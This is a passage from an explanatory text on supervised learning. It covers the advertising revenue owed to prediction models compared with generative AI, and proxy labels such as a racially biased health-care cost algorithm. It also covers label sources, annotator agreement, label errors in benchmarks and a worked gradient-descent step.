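Advertising revenue overstates what the models behind it contribute. Without its advertising models, Meta would still have billions of users and many advertisers who want to reach them, whereas Anthropic would have almost nothing to sell without its models. The size of the overstatement depends on what we assume Meta would use instead.

In the earlier auction between two advertisers, a website without click predictions would show the ad with the higher bid and earn $20 per thousand showings instead of $25, so the model accounts for a fifth of the $25.

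That example uses invented numbers. Real estimates exist for smaller changes:

- **Against the previous model.** If revenue moved in step with the 1.52% gain from Meta's five half-year rounds of new models, the gain would be worth nearly $4 billion a year at current advertising sales.
- **Against the same kind of model with poorer data.** In 2021 Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people, which cost Meta many of the purchase records that served as its labels. Meta's finance chief estimated the loss at about $10 billion for 2022, a little under a tenth of its advertising revenue.

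Neither estimate covers the loss of all prediction, which would cost far more and which no large platform is likely to test. Deep learning should instead be compared with simpler models, because Google was already using them to rank ads by predicted click rates before it adopted deep networks. Those models were close relatives of the word-weight spam filter. Supervised learning as a whole may deserve the large share that Ng gave it, but the part that deep networks added is smaller.

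Revenue growth is also a poor guide to how much of commercial deep learning is supervised prediction. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Better predictions can raise the price because advertisers pay more for ads that sell more, but a strong economy or more competition among advertisers can also raise it. Meta can show more ads because better recommendations keep people in the app, or because it has more users and more ad space.

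The comparison with generative AI therefore depends on how much of Google's and Meta's advertising revenue comes from prediction models, which is unknown. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic equals 24% of that advertising revenue, so prediction is still the larger business among these four companies only if its models bring in more than that share. The evidence is not enough to tell whether they do. Both prediction and generative AI also earn money outside these companies, prediction in areas such as fraud detection, lending and online shopping.

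Advertising is more clearly ahead on profit. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026. Meta's advertising, by contrast, pays for much of the company's investment in AI. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, judged that the advertising business was still growing fast enough to support one of the largest building programmes in the industry. However, Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin had fallen to 20% from 40% a year earlier, partly because of legal costs, and EconoTimes reported negative free cash flow after $34.91 billion of capital spending in the quarter. Some of the hardware Meta is buying also runs its advertising models, so the spending is not all for generative AI.

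### Computing load

Prediction once accounted for most of the computing as well as most of the revenue. Google's engineers reported that in July 2016 plain layered networks, of the kind used for ranking, made up about 61% of the work on the company's own AI chips. Networks for sequences, including its translation system, made up another 29%. Facebook's engineers reported around 2019 that recommendation models took about four-fifths of the computing the company used to run AI models, but both companies' figures are now out of date.

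The balance was already shifting before ChatGPT appeared. Google's engineers reported that by October 2022, more than half of the chips training the company's models were working on transformers, the network design behind language models, and about a quarter on recommendation models. But many of those transformers were relatives of BERT, which companies usually fine-tune on labelled examples for jobs such as ranking search results, so the shares by network design are only a rough guide to how much of the training was supervised.

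The newest evidence comes from Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising but is designing its next chips mainly to run generative models. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) calls ranking and recommendation the company's dominant workload "before GenAI took off". Meta designed the oldest of the four chips, the MTIA 300, for that work and now uses it to train recommendation models. It adapted the next chip to handle generative models as well. The last two, due for mass deployment in 2027, are designed primarily to run generative models, with recommendation as a secondary use. Meta gives no percentages for these workloads.

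Generative models take so much computing partly because they write text one piece at a time, with a full pass through the network for each piece. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters per pass and writes a reply of 500 pieces. At one multiplication per parameter, the reply takes 50 trillion multiplications. An advertising model with 100 million parameters, about the size of Tencent's, would need about 100 million multiplications to score one ad, so the reply takes as much arithmetic as scoring 500,000 ads. Computing load reflects what a model costs to run, not what it earns, so generative AI could account for most of the load while prediction still earned most of the money.

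### The number of firms

Surveys of firms favour generative AI, although they rarely ask about the training method. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists the most common uses:

| Use of AI | Share of EU businesses, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Analysing written language | 11.8% |
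| Generating images, video or audio | 9.5% |
| Generating written or spoken language | 8.8% |
| Turning speech into text | 7.2% |

Two of the four rows are generation. Speech recognition is a classic product of supervised learning. Text analysis could be either, since a firm can sort customer complaints with a classifier trained on labels or by prompting a language model. Text analysis grew fastest, by 4.9 percentage points in a year, which suggests that many of the new adopters use language models.

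Machine learning for analysing data, the category closest to prediction from business records, ranks higher among large companies. It was their second most common AI technology after text analysis in Eurostat's 2024 survey, according to ioplus' *AI usage soars in European companies*. Large firms have more records to learn from and can afford specialists, while small firms can subscribe to a chatbot without either.

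American surveys separate generative AI more clearly, but they disagree widely about the totals. In a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey, included in a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison, firms employing 78% of workers used some form of AI, and firms employing 54% used generative AI. The 24-point gap is a rough minimum for other kinds of AI, because many firms that use generative AI use prediction too. The gap can also include AI that is not supervised learning, such as systems of hand-written rules.

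The Census Bureau, which surveys a much larger sample, found much lower AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms use AI. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, compared with 78% in the Atlanta Fed's survey on the same kind of weighting. Only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted for its AI questions replied. Among the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Workers who use generative AI do so mainly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Production, distribution and sourcing, where a firm might forecast demand or detect defects, are among the functions least likely to use AI.

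Respondents may also leave out the prediction models they depend on. The Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, warns that specialised software may contain machine learning without its users knowing (EIG, 2026). A small shop that takes cards, filters its email and buys ads on Instagram relies on at least three supervised models every day, run by its payment processor, its email provider and Meta. If the owner also uses a chatbot to write product descriptions, she would probably report only the chatbot as AI.

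Counting firms also gives Meta the same weight as that shop, so the count doesn't show that prediction is concentrated in a few companies that make billions of predictions a day. Among organisations already investing in AI in late 2024, generative AI and pattern-recognition models were used at similar rates. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) found that 60% of them used generative AI, 54% used rule-based systems and 51% used pattern-recognition models. The generative share is probably higher in 2026.

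### The number of deployed models

No statistical agency counts deployed models, but company disclosures suggest that prediction models are by far the most common kind. Meta alone has hundreds of advertising models in production. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell only a few models at a time, each serving a great many customers and tasks.

This measure is a weak indicator of importance because it depends on how companies divide the work. Suppose an insurer replaces ten classifiers that sort claims, letters and emails with ten prompts to one rented language model. The insurer now runs no models of its own, but it still makes the same ten kinds of decision. Companies are also consolidating their prediction models, as with Tencent's single model for 32 tasks. Either change lowers the count without reducing the number of decisions.

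### Whether language models have displaced prediction

Ng gave some of the best evidence against his own forecast in the same 2023 talk. He said that building a supervised system to judge whether restaurant reviews are positive or negative might take a month to collect the data, a few months to train the model and a few more to deploy it. He then wrote a few lines of code on stage that had an OpenAI model classify a sentence's sentiment within seconds. He said a team could deploy a system built this way in hours or days. That speed changes which projects companies attempt, and Ng saw firms build ten features, release them all and keep the ones people used.

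The case is stronger in 2026, because language models are far more capable and much office classification is a matter of reading something and sorting it, which no longer requires a large set of labels. New spending is also going toward language models. Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Generative AI may also account for some of the growth in advertising, since more searches give Google more chances to show ads. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the company's AI investments with driving growth in search queries, which rose at their fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported.

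This argument is right about tasks where a reader could supply the label, but it is much weaker where the label is a future event, such as a click, a missed loan payment or a disputed charge. A language model cannot learn from general text which of 300 ads a particular person will click tonight. The relevant information is in the platform's own logs, and training on them is the direct way to use it. A bidding system that handles 100,000 requests a second also cannot use as much computing on each one as a written reply requires.

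Supervised prediction has therefore been displaced most in new work on text, and hardly at all in the systems that earn advertising revenue. Those systems support a growing business, since Meta's advertising sales in a single quarter were about $13 billion higher than a year earlier.

### Counting next-word prediction as supervised

The main training task of language models, next-word prediction, is itself supervised learning under the broader definition described earlier, although this comparison has so far treated language models as an alternative to supervised learning. Ng told VentureBeat that he considered generative AI "very similar to supervised learning". If next-word training counts, almost all the revenue in this comparison comes from supervised learning.

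The table applies each definition to Google's and Meta's advertising revenue and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates. The middle row uses the one-fifth share from the invented auction.

| What counts as supervised learning | Advertising revenue credited to models | Supervised share of the revenue credited to models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on separately recorded labels | All of it | 81% |
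| Training on separately recorded labels | One fifth | 46% |
| Next-word training as well | Any share | Nearly 100% |

The broad definition makes the claim true but much less informative, because it puts click models and chatbots in the same category. A finished chatbot only partly fits the narrow definition. After next-word training, developers usually train it on example answers that people have written or approved, which is supervised learning in the strict sense, and then use reinforcement learning.

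The narrow definition is more useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a model. A click model predicts an event that the company will soon observe, so its engineers can compare yesterday's predictions with yesterday's clicks. A low next-word loss means that a language model predicts text well, but not that the answer it gave a customer was correct. To check the answer, somebody has to decide what a correct one is and record it.

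## Choosing what to predict and collecting the labels

Building a supervised model starts with choosing a target to predict. For a click model, the target and the label are nearly the same, because the company wants to know whether a user will click and its logs record whether the user clicked. Most targets are harder to record. A hospital wants to know which patients need extra care, and a college wants to know which applicants will do well, but no database records either one directly. Developers instead use a proxy label, which is something recorded that stands in for the target, such as medical bills or first-year grades. The model learns to predict the proxy, even when the proxy is a poor match for the target.

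### A health-care algorithm trained on cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of patients at a large academic hospital to compare 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

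The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Cost was a defensible label because insurers record it exactly for every patient, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

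The software also predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995, so checking the predictions against the labels would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe kidney disease.

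The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The likely reasons, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, are that even insured patients may lack transport, or time away from work and children, and that some trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. If equally sick people differ in cost by race, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate illness in the group that costs less. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

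They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, and tested them on a third of the data, which they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
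| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible, and all three models predict every outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

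The new label is still a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less may again look healthier than they are. Even an accurate measure of sickness might not identify the patients the programme would help most, who are the ones it should go to. Its designers assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and testing that would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

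When a label is a poor proxy for the target, adding inputs does not fix the problem and can make it worse. For example, patients who live near many clinics may run up higher bills without being sicker. A model given their postcode will predict their costs more accurately but their needs less accurately. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains when this happens and revisits the health-care case. Its rule is to leave out any input that, after accounting for the other inputs, is related to the proxy in one direction and to the target in the other. Applying the rule requires some measurement of the target.

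### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems, of which the health-care software is one. Their term "predictive optimization" covers any system that uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits the highest scorers fits the definition. A college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers does not, because that model copies past judgements and predicts no future event. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, the four researchers found 47 systems that might fit and examined eight closely. Each has a gap between what it should predict and what it was trained on:

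| System | What it is meant to predict | Label |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used by US courts before trial | Risk posed by a defendant | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
| Navigate, used by colleges | Dropping out | Varies by college, for example enrolment the next autumn |
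| Upstart, used by lenders | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

The mismatch between label and target is one of Wang and colleagues' seven objections. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that sets higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score can make that person more likely to reoffend, even if the score was accurate. The remaining objections are that the training data rarely match the place of use, that social outcomes are hard to predict at all, that systems work unequally well across groups, that people cannot effectively appeal, and that people change their behaviour to suit the score. For example, a proposed formula for allocating donor kidneys favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant. This would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed young would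 have had a better chance of a transplant.

Three cases give uneven support to the claim that outcomes are unpredictable. The strongest is a tool for pre-trial decisions that drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. Some courts that adopted it had a rate of violent reoffending less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its risk thresholds were far too severe there and courts detained too many people. The sepsis tool from the health software company Epic is weaker support. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and outside researchers measured 0.63, which shows that a vendor overstated its product, not that nobody could do better. A Dutch system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data that they could not challenge, and the government resigned over it. Whether a claim is fraudulent is a fact about the present,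 so this case bears more on the right of appeal than on predicting the future.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why theirs avoid the flaws. They also consider the objection that human decisions have the same faults. People judge inconsistently and expensively, have biases, and need not state any goal. Bureaucratic rules are often crude, and few governments test whether they work. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) supports the objection with a simulation of bail decisions in New York. In the simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk would have cut misconduct by released defendants by up to about a quarter with no more people in jail, or cut the number jailed by about 42% with no more misconduct.

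Wang and colleagues answer that machine learning is not the only alternative to intuition, because simple scoring formulas that a clerk can work out by hand are about as accurate on a range of tasks, and a government can test an ordinary rule as well as a model. The health-care case supports both sides. The researchers found the bias and removed most of it because every score depended on one recorded label, which counts against the claim that such flaws resist technical repair. No comparable change exists for the habits of a thousand doctors. The hospital's doctors, who could use their own judgement, enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores and ignored race. But the case also shows how long a flaw can last if nobody has to look for it, which is the best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers.

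*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tested the narrower concern that an arbitrary choice between models decides who gets in. It found no such effect, and its discussion stresses that this result does not resolve the broader objections. Wang's team and others have since shifted their focus from the accuracy of predictions to their use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that researchers should evaluate the prediction, the resulting decision and the final outcome together.

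### Where labels come from

Once developers have chosen what to predict, they need many labelled examples. The main sources of labels differ in price and in the kinds of errors the labels contain.

| Source | Cost | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural logs | Almost nothing once recording works | Seconds for a click, years for a loan | Record what people did, which may differ from what they wanted or needed |
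| Paid annotators | Seconds to minutes of work per label | Days or weeks for a large set | Slips, and different readings of vague instructions |
| Experts | Highest | Slow, because experts have other work | Blind spots that the profession shares |
| Programmed rules | The time to write the rules | Immediate | The same mistake every time a rule misfires |
| Other models | A small computing charge | Thousands of labels a minute or more | Consistent mistakes that look like real patterns |

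Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how much paid work good labels take. They relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street photographs that researchers use to test vision systems for driving. Drawing a box around one person took 44 seconds on average. Having eleven people answer "is this a pedestrian?" about a box took another 38 seconds in total. The best labels came from a longer procedure, which located people in two ways, split the question in two (is it a human, and what is the person doing?) and asked more workers about disputed cases. It took about 104 seconds for each box and another 125 for the questions. For 10,000 boxes, the quick method would take about 230 hours of work and the longer one about 635.

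Programmed rules save the labour of labelling by hand. A company sorting customer messages might label every message with the word "refund" as a complaint, then train a model on the results. Because the model is trained on whole messages, it can learn that "still waiting" and "third time" also occur in complaints, and so recognise a complaint that triggers no rule. It will also learn the rule's mistakes. If happy customers often write "thanks for the quick refund", the model will treat them as complaining too. Developers usually write many overlapping rules and estimate each one's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. This estimate fails if several rules share a mistake.

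### Labels that exist only for some cases

More logging can't supply every missing label. A lender, for example, sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, and it arises wherever a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Courts face it too, since nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

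The missing cases do more harm than they would if the lender had rejected people at random, because loan officers often decide using facts that never reach the database. Suppose 100 applicants have a low recorded income. The officer lends only to the twenty who bring a letter offering them a steady job, and one of them defaults. Of the eighty rejected applicants, 24 would have defaulted. The default rate in the data is 5%, but the rate for all 100 would have been 25%. A model trained on those records would recommend lending to all 100, and a test on past loans would also give a 5% default rate, because the test data leave out the rejected applicants too.

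The most direct remedy is for the lender to grant a small random sample of the loans it would normally refuse, accepting the losses from any defaults in order to get the missing labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applications, assigned at random, and one approves 900 while the other approves 700. The outcomes of the first officer's 900 loans are all known, and the model rejects the 200 it rates riskiest. The lender can then fairly compare the remaining 700 with the stricter officer's 700. If fewer of them defaulted, the model chose better than the stricter officer. The method needs random assignment, and the lender still learns nothing about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

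A deployed model makes the gap worse, since its own decisions then determine which labels the next model gets.

### Labels made by language models

A company with 100,000 customer messages to sort can send them to a large language model with written instructions, get all the labels the same day, and train a small, cheap classifier on them. A study can test, one task at a time, whether those labels can replace human ones. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a method in which several people label a shared sample. The test then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the language model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model qualifies if it does at least as well as half or more of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. Across ten data sets and six language models, some models qualified on some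 tasks, and the wording of the instructions changed the result.

Passing such a test does not make the labels safe for every use. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About a third of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half with small models. A model can label most messages correctly and still produce misleading results if its mistakes are unevenly spread. If it misreads complaints from one region more often than from another, the labels will show a regional difference that doesn't exist. Models have improved since, so such errors should be rarer, but an error rate alone still doesn't show where the errors are.

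These mistakes are hard to remove because they are consistent. If eleven people each label an item correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 98.8% of the time. Asking one model eleven times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. People who check the model's labels may miss them too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to name the object in a box on an image, sometimes with a suggested answer. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of workers who chose that answer by almost 17 percentage points. The increase was about 6 points for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and there was no increase for KITTI. The suggestions came from earlier workers, but a model's suggestions could plausibly have the same effect.

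*Loss Knows Best* (Alwis, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists data sets prepared with the help of language models as a source of substantial unchecked label errors. Model-made labels work better when used alongside recorded outcomes. The click model of Ploshkin and colleagues, described earlier, learned from both a larger model's scores and real clicks, so the clicks could counteract the larger model's mistakes. Training language models on people's preferences between answers raises different problems, which belong with tasks where nobody can supply the right answer.

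### Measuring agreement

When people or models supply the labels, the usual quality check is to have two of them label the same items. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 customer messages as complaints or not:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 20 | 5 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. Some of that agreement would happen even if they labelled without reading. The first annotator answers yes 25% of the time and the second 30%, so if their answers were unrelated, they would agree on this share of items:

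$$p_e = 0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.60$$

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose instead that both annotators say yes to 2 messages and no to 83, and disagree on the same 15 as before. They still agree on 85% of all messages, but on only 2 of the 17 that either one called a complaint. Chance alone would give about 83% agreement overall, so kappa falls to 0.13.

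A high kappa means only that the annotators apply the same standard. Two clerks who copied patients' total costs from insurance claims would have agreed almost perfectly, but the label would still have been a poor measure of need.

### Careless mistakes and real disagreement

Kappa doesn't reveal why annotators differ, and the remedy depends on the reason. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research, which has long treated an answer as an imperfect measurement of something true. In their framework, the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

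$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is a steady tendency of the annotator, such as strictness or a lack of medical knowledge, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip from tiredness or distraction. For labels that are categories, the same terms raise or lower the odds of a correct answer. For tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive, people may reasonably hold different standards, so the framework lets each annotator have a personal true label, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$.

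Having the same people label the same items twice helps to show why annotators disagree. If one annotator calls the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and another calls it harmless both times, neither is being careless. If someone changes her answer on an easy item that everyone else labels the same way, she probably slipped. If everyone wavers on a remark, it is ambiguous without its context. Repeat labels can't distinguish an annotator who regularly misses sarcasm from one with a different standard, so annotators also need to give their reasons.

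Chew and colleagues tested the framework on data from four people, who had each labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each choice. Two months later the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and accepted roughly nine in ten. The odds that a label differed from the majority's were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. But annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous items, so those who had departed from the majority often had a reading they could still defend. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more readily than other pairs did.

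Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences in interpretation. It is suggestive, but it comes from four people and one task. The ninefold figure is also partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to mark items as ambiguous. They note that two annotators may agree because they use the same bad shortcut.

Developers can correct slips by collecting a second label and taking a vote. Ambiguous items need better instructions or more context. When people hold different standards, a vote discards information about how they split, so developers can train on the split itself. For the earlier newsletter that 60% of readers consider spam, the label can be 0.6 instead of 1. The loss is then $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$, while a majority label of 1 would push the prediction towards certainty.

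### Errors in well-known test sets

Label errors also get into test sets, where they distort the measured performance of every model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then had crowd workers check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers usually use to compare image classifiers.

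Penquitt and colleagues (2026) studied object detection, in which a model has to find and name every object in a picture. They had crowd workers relabel four standard image collections, with at least eleven answers for each object. Most errors were objects that nobody had labelled. Experts then reviewed a sample of images and counted how many visible objects each set of labels had missed.

| Collection | Change in number of labelled objects | Objects missed by original labels | Objects missed by new labels |
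|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

These figures overstate the problem for anyone who cares mainly about large, obvious objects. Many of the missing objects were small, and KITTI's original rules required annotators to ignore whole regions of some pictures. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that the workers had identified with high confidence, missing objects fell from 57.4% of the original number of labels to 2.4% in KITTI, and from 44.1% to 7.3% in COCO. The object names in the new labels were no more accurate than those in the originals, with about 4% wrong in both versions of COCO.

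Model scores changed a good deal. Average precision, the usual score, goes up when a detector finds the labelled objects and down when it reports objects that are not in the labels. On COCO, the detector Grounding DINO fell from 56.9 to 52.1. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of models as largely stable, which fits COCO but not KITTI. On KITTI, three detectors trained on the original labels fell from between 65 and 79 to about 27, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The three had learned to leave out the same objects as the original annotators, which raised their scores on the old test set.

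Random errors do less damage. If a share $e$ of the labels in a two-category test set has been flipped at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

because it scores when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. With 5% of labels flipped, a model that is 97% accurate scores 92.3%, and one that is 95% accurate scores 90.5%. A perfect model would score 95%. The order survives, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, and the better model's advantage looks smaller than it is. In truth it makes 40% fewer errors than its rival, but by the measured scores it makes only 19% fewer.

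Labelling errors that follow a pattern can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose the annotators made the same mistake on one kind of item, which makes up 5% of both the training and the test data. A model that learned their mistake would score 100%, while a model that was always right would score 95%. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in real models. On ImageNet's original labels, the larger network ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 would score higher if the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set were 6 percentage points higher. Larger networks seem better at learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

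### Finding and correcting label errors

Checking every label by hand costs as much as labelling again, so most methods use a model to choose which labels people should recheck. They rely on the loss being large when a confident model disagrees with a label. Alwis and colleagues train a model on one part of the data and save a copy after each pass through it. They then run every saved copy on a separate part, whose labels they want to check, and average the loss on each item over the $E$ copies:

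$$\mathrm{CSL}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_e(x),\, y\big)$$

Suppose three successive copies of a spam filter give an email probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.97 of being spam. If its label is "spam", the average loss is 0.22. If its label is "legitimate", the average loss is 2.24, and the email goes near the top of the list for review. Because the copies never trained on that email, they cannot have memorised its label.

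The method worked well on videos of gallbladder operations in which every frame carries a label for the stage of surgery. When the researchers deliberately changed some labels, a wrongly labelled frame ranked above a correct one 92% of the time. When they swapped two stages of an operation instead, the figure was 78.5%. They warn that a high loss does not prove an error, since rare or unusual cases also produce high losses. A reviewer who deletes every high-loss example may remove those from which the model could learn most. Northcutt's team found the same problem on a larger scale, with crowd workers confirming errors in only about half of the labels that the algorithm had flagged.

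Deliberate errors are also easier to find than real ones. Penquitt and colleagues tested three published methods on the real errors in the four object detection collections, along with a simpler method that lists the objects a detector reports but the labels lack, most confident first. The simpler method did best on every collection, but at its best setting on COCO, only 38% of the listed items were real errors, and the list contained about half of all the errors. The list also cannot include objects that the detector missed. In the earlier KITTI study, the methods missed up to 66% of the pedestrian errors.

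Correcting labels can introduce new errors. Penquitt and colleagues asked workers a single question, "is this a pedestrian?", about each suspicious box. The answers added several hundred new errors to the labels, and the researchers found that low-quality relabelling did more harm than good. The errors fell as they collected more answers per box. A team with a small budget may therefore do better to check a few hundred test labels thoroughly than to recheck thousands of training labels cheaply.

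None of these methods would have found the fault in the health-care software, because they look for labels that break a pattern, and a patient's recorded cost is correct and predictable. Discovering that a label misses its target requires a second measurement of the target, such as the blood tests and diagnoses that Obermeyer and colleagues linked to the scores. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needs fewer records for this comparison. Using the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method identified total cost as the biased label and helped to choose a better one from the three in the earlier table. This was possible because the hospital had already recorded the alternatives.

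## Training the model on labelled examples

Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks and simple models like the word-weight spam filter. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

### One training step in numbers

Take a spam filter with a single input $x$, the number of times the word "prize" appears in an email. It has one weight $w$ and one constant $b$, usually called the bias:

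$$s = wx + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Training starts with both parameters at 0. The first email contains "prize" twice and is labelled spam, so $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. The score $s$ is 0, the predicted probability of spam is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. For the logistic loss, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p-y$$

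which gives −1.0 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias. A slope of −1.0 means that raising $w$ by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.01, and a direct check agrees: with $w = 0.01$, the loss is 0.683.

The algorithm multiplies each slope by a step size, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 and the bias 0.05. The score is now 0.25, the prediction 0.562 and the loss 0.576. On a second step with the same email, the slopes are −0.88 and −0.44, and the prediction rises to 0.615. The corrections get smaller as the prediction approaches the label.

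A step size that is too large can make the model worse. Suppose a model with one weight, $w$, predicts a number as $wx$, where $x = 2$, the correct answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error. At $w = 0$ the loss is 1 and the slope is −4. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.4 and the prediction to 0.8, close to the answer. A step size of 0.3 moves the weight to 1.2 and the prediction to 2.4, and the loss nearly doubles. Builders usually find a good step size by trial and error, then reduce it as training goes on.

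### Backpropagation through many layers

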